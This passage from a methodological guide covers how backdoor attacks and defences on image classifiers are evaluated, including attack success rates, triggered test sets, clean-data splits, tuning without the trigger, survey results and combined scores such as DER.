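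Testing one image per model also loses information about how an attack fails. Suppose one attack always succeeds on 60% of the triggered images, while another succeeds on all of them in 60% of training runs and on none in the rest. Both would succeed in about 60 of 100 single-image trials, and both would have an average ASR of 60%. Only the class-wide rates from each run would show the difference, so they are worth publishing next to the average.

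The number of trials may need checking too. Ten yes-or-no results can only give multiples of 10%, but Souri and colleagues report a Poison Success of 13.75% on one network. That figure requires at least 80 results, so they must have tested each pair several times on that network, presumably by retraining the model. Stating the rate as a count, such as 11 of 80, would make the number of trials clear.

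The choice of images and classes can also affect these rates. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced random class pairs with the fixed pair from an earlier paper, the success rate of feature collision, a triggerless attack, fell from 92% to 80%. The rate for convex polytope fell from 88% to 83%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The word "target" causes further confusion. In this literature, the "target class" is often the class of the images that the attacker wants misclassified, and the class the attacker wants as output is called the "intended" or "base" class. Souri and colleagues use "target class" for the desired output when they introduce the attack, but for the class that receives the trigger when they define ASR. Applying the usual rule of excluding the "target class" to that second definition would remove every image that should be counted.

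### Building the triggered test set

Codebases differ in how they choose the test images, when they add the trigger and whether they keep the result.

BackdoorBench has separate trigger functions for training and test images, so an attack can use a stronger trigger at test time. Everyone who loads a saved BackdoorBench attack tests on the same triggered images. The limit on the sum implies that the code excludes the target class. If so, the loaded test set for an attack that targets one CIFAR-10 class should contain 9,000 images.

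The tutorial for BackdoorMBTI uses the same settings to create the poisoned training set and the triggered test set, including a poisoning rate of 10%. That rate should apply only to training, because every image that counts towards ASR needs the trigger. If code applied it to the test set as well, only 1,000 of the 10,000 images would have the trigger. A perfect backdoor would then appear to have an ASR of about 19%, because the model would give the target label to those 1,000 images and to roughly 900 airplanes without the trigger.

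In *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues used 100 pairs of clean and triggered images for each model and trained 10 models per setting. The original WaNet script counts all 10,000 test images, so its WaNet scores have a different denominator from BackdoorBench's, even if the classifier and the warp are identical.

When a toolkit doesn't document its choice, the user can determine it by counting the dataset's images in each original class, which takes a few lines of code. *BackdoorBox* (2023), which describes another Python toolbox for backdoor research, lists among its features access to intermediate outputs such as the poisoned dataset and the attacked model.

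Saving the test set or the trigger file is essential for hidden-trigger attacks, such as the one by Souri and colleagues, because the patch never appears in the training data. If the patch is lost, nobody can recover it from the poisoned images or check the ASR of a published model.

**Random augmentation.** Test images should not normally be randomly cropped or flipped. The BackdoorMBTI tutorial only converts them to numerical arrays. If a script reuses the usual CIFAR-10 training transformations after adding the white square, the crops remove or damage many of the squares, as they do in training. A model that responds perfectly to a complete square would then have an ASR between about 31% and 60%, depending on how it handles partial ones. The result would also vary between runs.

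Flipping an image can greatly reduce the success of an attack aimed at that image alone. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target images horizontally before testing, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 40%. This is a useful test of whether an attack would survive small changes in the real world, but it is a different measure from success on the original image and needs its own column.

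**Fixed preprocessing.** Resizing and centre crops can damage a trigger even though they aren't random. Souri and colleagues resize ImageNet images to 256 by 256 pixels, keep the central 224 by 224, and use a 30 by 30 patch. If a replication put that patch in a corner before the crop, only a 14 by 14 piece would remain, less than a quarter of its area. A corner patch of 16 by 16 or smaller would disappear entirely. Looking at a few triggered images exactly as the network receives them catches this error.

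It also helps to save a table with one row per test image, containing its index, its true class and the model's predictions with and without the trigger. For CIFAR-10 that is only 10,000 rows. Anyone can then recompute ASR with or without images from the target class, compute it for a single source class, or check robust accuracy, without running the model again.

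## Dividing clean data between defence, tuning and testing

Clean images have four uses in a backdoor experiment. Most are used to train the model. The defence uses a smaller group, called the defender's clean set. A third group is for tuning, or choosing settings such as a pruning threshold or the stopping epoch. The last group is for the final test, and the experimenter should not change any settings after seeing its results. Sharing images between any two of these groups distorts the results, and the kind of distortion depends on which two share them.

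| Groups that share images | Effect |
|---|---|
| Training and defender's clean set | The model already fits the images, so a defence may learn little from them |
| Training and tuning | Clean accuracy on the tuning images is close to 100% and hides damage |
| Training and final test | Clean accuracy is too high, before and after the defence |
| Defender's clean set and tuning | The defence has fitted the images that should show when to stop |
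| Defender's clean set and final test | Clean accuracy is too high, but only after the defence |
| Tuning and final test | The chosen setting may suit these particular images by luck |

Images used to tune a defence's hyperparameters count towards the clean data it needs. A method that fine-tunes on 500 images but needs another 2,500 to choose its learning rate uses 3,000 clean images.

### Where the defender's clean set comes from

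The defender's clean set can consist of images the model trained on, as with BackdoorBench's 5% of the training data, or of images the model has never seen. Unseen images can come from the test set or from part of the training set that the experimenter holds back.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) prunes neurons whose weights, when slightly changed, make the model misclassify clean images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), the backdoored model trains on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the defence uses some or all of the other 10%. The main results use 500 of those 5,000 images. The paper's pseudocode is misleading because it reads each batch "from training set", so someone working from it alone could give the defence images that the model had already been trained on.

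Holding images back also changes the attack. With 45,000 training images, a 5% poisoning rate means 2,250 poisoned images instead of 2,500.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean set. It then trains the original on the same images while bringing its attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds, closer to the copy's. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, give every defence 5% of the "clean training data". It is unclear from that phrase whether the backdoored model had also trained on those images.

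I-BAU alternates between finding one small change that makes the model misclassify many clean images and training the model to withstand it. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) reports that it works with as few as 100 clean images. This count does not identify where the images come from, so anyone rerunning I-BAU should check which images the data loader opens and whether the model trained on them.

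The source of the clean data matters most for fine-tuning, because a model that already classifies those images correctly has little to learn from them. Wu and colleagues may have seen this with the label-consistent attack, where fine-tuning affected the backdoor much less at a 5% poisoning rate than at 10%. Before the defence, the model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at 5% and 92% at 10%. They suggest that the looser fit at 10% let fine-tuning change the weights more.

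Another possible explanation is that the model needs the trigger to recognise the target class. If the dataset was CIFAR-10, a 10% poisoning rate means that the attack altered every training image in that class, and Turner and colleagues found this dependence when they poisoned a whole class. About a tenth of the fine-tuning images belong to the target class, so failing on roughly seven in ten of them would lower accuracy from 99% to 92%. Fine-tuning would then work by showing the model the target class without the trigger. Measuring accuracy for each class would help to distinguish between the explanations.

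The effect of fine-tuning on the label-consistent attack differed widely between the two defence papers. In the ANP experiments, fine-tuning on 500 held-back images reduced ASR from 99.9% to 12.5%. Li, Lyu and colleagues used 2,500 images and reduced ASR only from 99.2% to 75.1%. The smaller set may have worked better because the network had not seen its images during training, but the networks, learning rates and attack settings also differed.

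A better-controlled test would train one model on 47,500 images and run the same defence on it twice, once with 2,500 clean images from the training set and once with the 2,500 held out from training. Any consistent difference between the results would come from whether the model had trained on the defence's clean images.

Using images the model was not trained on is also more realistic when the model was downloaded. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic when a model has many users, and recommend similar images from outside the training set. They also have the defender use the trusted set both to measure clean accuracy and as a reference for spotting anomalies. These two uses need separate images if the accuracy is to count as a final result.

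The right division depends on whether the experimenter trains the model or downloads it. These two would work for CIFAR-10.

| Use | New model | Downloaded model trained on all 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 45,000 training images | 50,000 training images |
| Defender's clean set | 2,500 held-back training images | 2,500 test images |
| Tuning | 2,500 held-back training images | 1,000 test images |
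| Final test | 10,000 test images | 6,500 test images |

At 94% accuracy, reducing the test set from 10,000 images to 6,500 raises the standard error only from 0.24 to 0.29 percentage points. Neither division reproduces BackdoorBench's setting, so comparing results with its published numbers also requires a run on images from the training set.

### Two errors in drawing the images

If an attacker has poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and the experimenter draws 2,500 images from it at random as a clean set, without consulting the poison index, about 250 of them will be poisoned.

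The effect depends on how the 250 images are labelled. If they have the trigger and the target label, fine-tuning on them reinforces the backdoor and the defence looks weak. If the code has restored their true labels, fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore the trigger and the defence looks far too good. Cover samples also keep their true labels and can help a defence in the same way, so they don't belong in the clean set either.

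Removing the altered images can unbalance the classes. In a clean-label attack on half the target class, only 2,500 of the remaining 47,500 images belong to it. A random clean set of 2,500 would then have about 130 images from that class instead of 250. If the attack altered the whole class, none are left. Fine-tuning on the other nine classes could make the model stop predicting the target class, which would lower ASR without removing the backdoor in any useful sense. Drawing the same number from each class avoids this, but the experimenter may have to take the missing images from the original dataset.

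Testing a defended model on images that the defence has used can inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose the defender's clean set is 2,500 of the 10,000 test images and the experimenter still tests on all 10,000. If the defended model classifies all of those 2,500 correctly and 92% of the other 7,500, the measured accuracy is 94%, two points higher than on the images the defence hasn't used.

The 2,500 images also have to be removed from the triggered test set, because it contains the same photographs with a trigger added. If the classes are the same size, removing them from both sets leaves 7,500 clean test images and 6,750 triggered ones from outside the target class. The undefended model has to be measured on these same images, or the results before and after the defence will come from different test sets.

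### How much clean data a defence gets

Dunnett and colleagues tested how well 16 methods for removing backdoors from trained models perform with smaller amounts of clean data. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poisoning rates into 288 scenarios. They gave each method 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, with ten random draws at each size. The full grid would have 138,240 runs, but they report 122,236, partly because they ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10.

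Counting images per class gives a very different scale from counting a percentage of the training set.

| Dataset | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class | 5% of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| GTSRB | 86 | 430 | 4,300 | 1,960 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The largest setting is therefore less generous than BackdoorBench's 5% on CIFAR-10 and four times as generous on Tiny ImageNet.

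Pruning methods were generally steadier than fine-tuning methods as the clean set shrank. ANP kept its clean accuracy, although its median ASR rose. Three fine-tuning methods, NAD, FT-SAM and PBE, lost much more clean accuracy with small sets and also got worse at assigning triggered images to their true class. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Fine-tuning can adjust millions of weights to fit as few as 20 images, while ANP learns only one value per neuron.

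Across all settings, none of the newer pruning methods had better median results than fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. Only FT-SAM and SAU, which trains the model on artificial triggered images, beat ordinary fine-tuning at both lowering ASR and restoring correct predictions, but both lost more clean accuracy. These rankings are for default or published hyperparameters, and a learning rate that suits 2,500 images may work poorly for 20.

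Li, Lyu and colleagues also found that NAD lowers ASR further when it has more clean data. Averaged over six attacks, it reduced ASR from 99.0% to 35.9% with 1% of the training data and to 7.2% with 5%. With 20%, ASR was almost zero.

The 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues is newer, but its experiments varied the dataset, network, attack and poisoning rate instead. On ImageNet-1K, NAD and I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy with every network. A clean set of 2,500 images would contain two or three from each of the 1,000 classes, so anyone repeating that result should first check how many images per class the defence used.

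### Tuning without the trigger

Measuring ASR requires triggered images, which the defender normally doesn't have. If the experimenter chooses a threshold or stopping epoch because it gives the lowest ASR, the defence benefits from information unavailable in real use.

NAD's main setting, β, controls how strongly the attention maps of the two models must agree. Li, Lyu and colleagues used a different β for each attack, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They refer readers to a table for more details of the defence settings, but that table covers the attacks and doesn't list β.

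Facts about the attack, as well as images, can leak into a defence. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, counted Neural Cleanse as successful against three of their nine attacks, but two of those successes came only after they supplied the target class.

Choosing a model by ASR alone can also select one that is too inaccurate to use. In one NAD run against BadNets, ASR was lowest after the first epoch, at 1.4%, but clean accuracy was only 47%. After the fifth epoch, ASR was 4.2% and clean accuracy was 82%. Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy on separate clean images no longer improves, which a defender can do.

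Clean accuracy is not always a safe guide. The ANP experiments gave the defence 500 clean images against the Blended attack, and varied how far the search may change each neuron (the budget) and how many steps the search takes.

| Budget | Steps | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 93.6% | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 92.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 93.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 94.3% | 31.3% |

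At each budget, the setting with the higher clean accuracy leaves far more of the backdoor in place. A defender who chose the most accurate of the four models would be left with an ASR of 31%.

There are several ways to tune without the real trigger:

- **An accuracy floor.** For NAD, Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This works if a stronger setting always removes more of the backdoor, as they say it does for β. It is unsafe for ANP, where taking more steps helped at one budget and hurt at the other.
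- **A known attack.** The defender can plant a backdoor of their own and tune on that. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, a setting that worked well against BadNets also worked against Blended. Results on the attack used for tuning then need to be kept apart from results on the others.
- **A false-alarm rate.** For a method that rejects suspicious inputs, the defender can choose the threshold that rejects a fixed share of clean images. Veldanda and Garg used 3% for STRIP. With 100 clean images, only three determine the threshold, so it will be imprecise.

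A defence tuned on a known attack may fail if the real attacker trains differently. Veldanda and Garg found that fine-pruning worked on a face-recognition model with a sunglasses trigger but failed after they retrained the model with the same attack and different settings. In the second model, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons, so fine-pruning could no longer identify which neurons to prune.

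Dunnett and colleagues object that any tuning on clean images leaves fewer for the defence. With 100 clean images, setting 20 aside leaves 80, and each of the 20 counts for five percentage points of measured accuracy. One remedy is to divide the 100 into five groups and run the defence five times for each candidate setting, leaving out a different group each time and measuring accuracy on it. The experimenter can choose a setting by its average accuracy, then run the defence once more on all 100 images. If every setting is fixed in advance, no clean images are needed for tuning.

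### Searching a training set for poisoned images

A defence that inspects the training set tries to find the samples listed in the poison index, so the experimenter can use the index to score the defence but not to choose its threshold.

The score also depends on how rare poisoned images are. Suppose a method finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 1% poison, it finds 475 of the 500 poisoned images and flags 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, is 475 out of 2,950, or about 16%.

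| Poisoned share of 50,000 images | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 48 of 50 | About 2,500 | 2% |
| 1% | 475 of 500 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 5% | 2,375 of 2,500 | 2,375 | 50% |
| 10% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 2,250 | 68% |
| 50% | 23,750 of 25,000 | 1,250 | 95% |

The method would therefore have 95% precision in a test on equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, but at realistic poisoning rates most of the images it flags would be clean. To reach even 50% precision when 1% of images are poisoned, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the clean images.

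Low precision may be acceptable if the defender only wants to delete suspicious images and retrain. At 1% poison, deleting all 2,950 flagged images removes 5% of the clean data and leaves 25 poisoned images. Those 25 may still matter, because they are about 0.05% of the original dataset, which *Narcissus* reports is enough for its attack. The only way to tell whether the backdoor survives is to retrain on the remaining images and measure ASR.

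The table assumes that the detection rate is the same at every poisoning rate, but with real methods it can vary widely. Wu and colleagues ran anti-backdoor learning against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 images it isolated were poisoned. At 5%, none were, although a random choice of 500 would have included about 25. This attack makes its images harder to recognise, so the model may have learned them too late for a method that isolates images learned early.

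If the method also needs trusted images as a reference, they should not be among the images it searches. Because they are already known to be clean, counting them as correct decisions would lower the method's false-alarm rate.

### Judging whole models

Some defences, such as Neural Cleanse, check whether an entire model has a backdoor. Testing them takes a collection of clean and backdoored models, and each model counts as one example.

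The clean and backdoored models need the same training recipe. If the clean ones come from a library that trains for 200 epochs and the backdoored ones from a script that trains for 100, a detector may separate them by length of training and score well without having learned anything about backdoors. Differences in the optimiser, augmentation or library version can have the same effect.

Using a single recipe for every model is also a problem, because the detector might work only for that recipe. Veldanda and Garg found that the properties of backdoored networks can vary significantly with settings such as the learning rate. It is best to train both clean and backdoored models with each of several recipes. Testing on models from a recipe not used to train the detector shows whether its results hold for other recipes.

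The clean models are also useful for evaluating backdoor removal. Abad and colleagues found that most defence papers don't discuss what happens when the model has no backdoor, and recommend reporting clean accuracy in that case. This shows how much accuracy a user would lose by applying the defence to a model that was never attacked.

Checkpoints from one training run, and any fine-tuned copies of them, have to stay in the same split. The models from epochs 90 and 100, for example, have similar weights and the same trigger, so if one is in the detector's training set and the other is in its test set, the detector can recognise a run it was trained on. A claim that a detector works on unfamiliar triggers also requires all models with the same trigger to be in one split.

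Counting checkpoints as separate models also makes the result look more certain than it is. Twenty runs with ten checkpoints each give 200 checkpoints. If the detector classifies 80% of them correctly, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the checkpoints of each run always get the same verdict, there are only 20 independent examples, and the standard error is 8.9 points.

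## Re-running a defence and comparing it with published results

Re-running a defence works best in a fixed order, because each step rules out one explanation for a bad result in the next:

1. Confirm that the undefended model has the expected clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR).
2. Run the defence on a model with no backdoor.
3. Run it with the same settings on the backdoored model.
4. Report clean accuracy and ASR before and after the defence, the running time and every run that failed.

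The first step matters because the ASR without a defence limits how far a defence can reduce it. Abad and colleagues re-ran defences for their 2025 survey and measured an average ASR of 51% for Blended on CIFAR-100 with an undefended ResNet-18. Tajalli and colleagues reached 88.6% with the same dataset and network at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, lower than any rate in the survey. A defence that leaves an ASR of 5% would have reduced it by 46 percentage points in the first study and about 84 in the second.

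The second step reveals faulty settings with little computation. If a defence lowers the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 model from 94% to 40%, there is little point in testing it on a backdoored model until that is fixed. The equivalent check for a defence that filters training data is to run it on the unpoisoned dataset, count the images it removes and train on the rest. For a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the check is to measure the share of ordinary test images it rejects.

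In the third step, the first run should use an attack, dataset, network and clean set from the original paper, because only that run can show whether the published result reproduces. A run on a different dataset tests whether the defence generalises. A poor result on that dataset contradicts the paper only if the paper claimed the defence would work on it.

### What defence papers test

Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers on backdoor defences published at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. They added STRIP and fine-pruning, two popular methods from other venues. About 80% of the 183 papers have public code.

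The typical paper uses three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks, and compares its method with five or six others. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The survey's conclusion says 73% were tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with most papers using three datasets.

The attacks in these papers are also old. BadNets and Blended are the most common, and the newest of the top five is SIG. The survey dates SIG to 2021, citing a paper on a different subject, but Barni and colleagues published the attack in 2019, so the lag is longer than the survey suggests. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Only about 5% report running time.

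### What the survey's own experiments found

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The networks were ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single pattern optimised to mislead a network. They give the number of defences as 15 in some places and 16 in others, but they list 16. The main results cover 13 of these, and a separate test covers the other three, which assess whole models.

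Metasift searches for a clean subset of a poisoned training set. PDB plants a harmless backdoor to counter the attacker's. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part. AIBD builds on the similarity between backdoors and adversarial examples. BadExpert is designed to detect triggered inputs when the model is in use.

The table shows averages over networks and attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, except for the "no defence" row, which is calculated from the survey's undefended results at all its poisoning rates. That row's ImageNet-1K figures leave out Narcissus and AdvDoor, which did not work on that dataset.

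| Defence | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.9% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | No result | No result |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| AIBD | 2.9% | 0.1% | No result | No result |
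| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

After I-BAU was applied on ImageNet-1K, the attack success rate was 0.9%, but clean accuracy was only 2.1%, so the defence had made the model useless as a classifier. AIBD did the same on CIFAR-100.

Some results did hold up. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less for patches and other simple added triggers, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Their average ASRs in the table are much higher because they did far worse against other attacks, such as Narcissus.

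Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, and it did so with all four networks, but it was among the worst on CIFAR-100. The results therefore don't support a rule that defences fail as datasets grow. The network also mattered, since on CIFAR-100 Trap and Replace reduced ASR to about 7% with DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% with ViT-B/16.

NAD's clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K is what a model would get by giving every image the same one of 1,000 labels, so its ASR of exactly 50.0% is not evidence that the defence half worked. A model that has collapsed in this way has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. At other poisoning rates, the average ASRs of NAD and of Reback, another defence that collapsed, were 42.9%, 57.1% and 62.5%. These match 3/7, 4/7 and 5/8, which is what averages over seven or eight collapsed models would produce.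 If the figures are such averages, they reflect only the share of models that collapsed to the target class and don't measure the backdoor.

BadExpert filters out inputs without changing the model, so it should not raise clean accuracy, but its accuracy on ImageNet-1K is about six points above the undefended average. The script may have measured accuracy only on the images that passed the filter, which would exclude some difficult ones, or BadExpert's average may cover a different mix of networks.

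The choice of denominator matters even more for ASR. Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 triggered images, and the model assigns 95 of the remaining 100 to the target class. ASR is 95% among the images that passed and 9.5% among all triggered images. Abad and colleagues say that backdoors remain active on the samples that such methods don't filter out, which suggests that they counted only the images that passed but doesn't confirm it. Anyone comparing a filter with these results should report both figures.

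The survey can't show how often published defence results reproduce, because its experiments leave out CIFAR-10, the dataset most of the original papers report results on. Abad and colleagues write that the loss of performance contradicts published claims. But if a paper made claims only about CIFAR-10, a failure on ImageNet-1K is important evidence against generalising those claims, not a contradiction of them.

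The survey has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It covers nine conferences and no journals. Its experiments use only images and include fewer than a tenth of the defences it lists, and these were chosen partly because their code was available and easy to integrate. The November 2025 version promises the experiment code and additional results after acceptance, so anyone planning to build on the figures should first check the repository for both.

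### Running the defence with no attack

The survey also ran each defence at a poisoning rate of zero. These are the clean accuracies, again averaged over networks.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | ImageNet-1K, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | No result |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | No result |

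These runs separate the accuracy lost to the defence from the accuracy lost to the attack. NAD lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by nearly 12 points on models that had no backdoor. With 1% of the training images poisoned, accuracy was only another four points lower. Anyone using NAD at these settings would therefore see most of this loss, even if their model had never been attacked.

No-attack runs also show that the collapse on ImageNet-1K has little to do with backdoors. I-BAU and NAD damaged clean models as badly as poisoned ones, so the likely causes are the learning rate, the number of clean images or the preprocessing.

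A defence that does no harm in a no-attack run can still ruin a model trained on poisoned data. ABL left clean ImageNet-1K models unharmed but reduced accuracy to 0.2% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned. This is odd because ABL isolates and unlearns some images whether or not any are poisoned. The no-attack runs may have skipped the unlearning stage, which could be checked in a log of each stage.

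The clean baseline needs checking as well. In the survey's undefended results on ImageNet-1K, ResNet-18 scored 57.7% without an attack and between 63.8% and 65.2% with one. Poisoning shouldn't improve a model by six points or more, so the clean runs probably differed in some other way. Using 57.7% as the baseline would understate how much accuracy any defence loses on that network.

The no-attack run is essential for methods that judge whole models, because a detector that flags every model would identify all the poisoned ones. Abad and colleagues tested three such methods (Neural Cleanse, BAN and Unicorn) by poisoning ten models and counting how many each method identified. The methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus ones. The description of the test mentions only poisoned models.

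### Time limits and failed runs

The survey's 2,798 successful runs, not counting Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half per run. The whole study, including preparation and failed attempts, used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

Incompatibility clustering (a data filter), AIBD and PDB did not finish within 10 hours, and all three are missing from the ImageNet-1K results. Some other runs hit a limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Abad and colleagues leave a gap in the results wherever a defence failed.

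Reporting no result for a failed run is honest, but it can make the average look better than it should. For example, if a defence reduces ASR from 100% to 5% on three networks and times out on a fourth, the average over completed runs is 5%. Counting the failed run as an undefended model, which is what the user would be left with, raises the average to 29%. Publishing the number of attempted and completed runs beside each average lets readers work out either figure. The reason for each failure is also worth recording, because a run that times out at 10 hours might finish with more time, while a crash on greyscale images, which Unicorn's unmodified code could not handle, is due to a missing feature.

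Running times need to be labelled as per model or per image. Pang and colleagues reported running times for TrojanZoo on a single graphics card, with some methods timed per model and others per image.

| Defence | Time | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.18 seconds | Per image |
| NEO (covers parts of the image to find a trigger) | 7.7 seconds | Per image |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 minutes | Per model |
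| Fine-pruning | 35 minutes | Per model |
| Adversarial retraining | 4.7 hours | Per model |

They concluded that most defences add little overhead. But at 7.7 seconds per image, NEO would need about 21 hours to check the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which is longer than any other method in the table takes to process a model.

The conclusion also depends on the datasets, because the "ImageNet" in *TrojanZoo* has only ten classes. Neural Cleanse works through the classes one at a time. If its 30 minutes are for a ten-class dataset, it would take about 50 hours on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, even with images of the same size, and exceed both of the survey's time limits. A useful report therefore gives the hardware, the number of classes, the image size and the time to train the same model without a defence.

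### Default or tuned settings

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings from its official code. They call this the only fair and realistic option, because most papers chose their settings by experiment and give no method for choosing them in a new situation. They concede that the defaults "probably did" understate how well several defences perform.

Running a defence on a new problem with its default settings fairly tests the claim that it works without adjustment. It is a poor test of the underlying idea, though, because if the defence was developed on CIFAR-10, its learning rate and number of steps will have been chosen to suit CIFAR-10.

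The ImageNet-1K results show the weakness of relying on defaults alone. NAD's default settings reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which a defender with any clean images would notice and respond to by lowering the learning rate or discarding the result. The figure therefore shows that the defaults don't transfer, but not how well NAD would work for a defender who checked the output.

The alternative is to tune every defence with equal effort, which measures what each method can achieve within a given budget. This is allowed by the survey's guidelines, under which a new method with default settings should be compared with others at their default settings, and a tuned method with others that received the same tuning. The guidelines rule out the common practice of tuning one's own method and running the others as downloaded.

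Equal tuning effort is hard to define because it could mean an equal number of runs or equal running time. With the running times from Pang and colleagues, 20 runs would take 10 hours for Neural Cleanse and 94 for adversarial retraining. A limit of 20 hours would instead allow 40 runs of the first and four of the second. Defences with more settings also need more runs. Twenty runs can cover one setting thoroughly, but testing every combination of two values for each of five settings takes 32. However effort is measured, the tuning must not use the real trigger.

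Tuning a defence instead of using its defaults matters more for some methods than for others. Wu and colleagues found the pruning defences sensitive to their main setting, but on CIFAR-10 changing the main setting of ABL or I-BAU made little difference. Yet I-BAU is one of the methods that collapsed on ImageNet-1K at its defaults. Either I-BAU is more sensitive to its main setting on a larger dataset, or the setting that mattered was not the one Wu and colleagues varied.

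Veldanda and Garg argue that the attack needs tuning as well. They propose that researchers search for attack settings that beat the defence and defence settings that beat the attack, as in a two-player game. This measures how the defence performs against a determined attacker, which researchers cannot measure by using default settings or by tuning the defence against a fixed attack. It also takes the most work, since each change on one side requires a new search on the other.

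For most reruns, a practical compromise is to publish one result with the default settings and another with the best setting from a short list fixed in advance, chosen by clean accuracy or another measure available to a defender. The difference between them shows how much the method depends on tuning. The results should name the repository and version the defaults come from, because a benchmark's reimplementation may have different defaults from the original code.

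### Combined scores

A single score makes it easier to rank defences, but it can hide both a weak attack and a ruined model. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which an earlier defence paper introduced:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Both falls are fractions, so a drop from 100% to 5% counts as 0.95. If clean accuracy falls from 94% to 90% at the same time, DER is (0.95 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.955.

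| Case | ASR | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack, small loss of accuracy | 100% to 5% | 94% to 90% | 0.955 |
| Weak attack, no loss of accuracy | 30% to 5% | 94% to 94% | 0.625 |
| Model destroyed | 80% to 0% | 70% to 0% | 0.55 |
| Defence does nothing | 100% to 100% | 94% to 94% | 0.5 |
| Defence strengthens the backdoor | 30% to 60% | 94% to 94% | 0.5 |

The defence leaves an ASR of 5% in both of the first two cases, and in the second it doesn't reduce accuracy. The second case still scores far lower because the attack was weak to begin with. An experimenter who reproduces an attack badly will therefore report a worse score for the defence, even if the defence worked as well as possible. With the survey's average ASR of 51% for Blended on ResNet-18, the highest possible DER would be about 0.76.

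Doing nothing scores 0.5, so a defence with a DER of 0.55 is close to useless, although its score may look middling on a scale from 0 to 1. The destroyed model scores above 0.5 because its ASR fell further than its accuracy. The formula also ignores any rise in ASR, so a defence that strengthens the backdoor gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged.

In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that, at a 5% poisoning rate with PreAct-ResNet18, most defences had a high DER against BadNets and a low one against Blended, and that scores for most defences fell sharply on Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that defences need testing on larger datasets. That may well be right, but the scores would also fall if the ASR without a defence were lower on Tiny ImageNet, so the comparison needs the ASR before each defence is applied.

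DER doesn't measure whether triggered images get their correct labels back. Wu and colleagues add the robust improvement rate to measure this, replacing the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. Suppose a defence reduces ASR from 100% to 1% and raises robust accuracy from 0% to 80%, with no loss of clean accuracy. DER is 0.995, but the robust improvement rate is 0.9 because 20% of triggered images are still misclassified.

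Abad and colleagues introduce a third score, the mean absolute difference score, which measures how much the ASR after a defence varies between datasets. For each combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, they compute the mean ASR over the datasets, then average the absolute differences between each dataset's ASR and that mean. If the ASR after a defence is 10% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet-1K, the mean is 35%, the differences are 25, 10 and 35 percentage points, and the score is 23.3.

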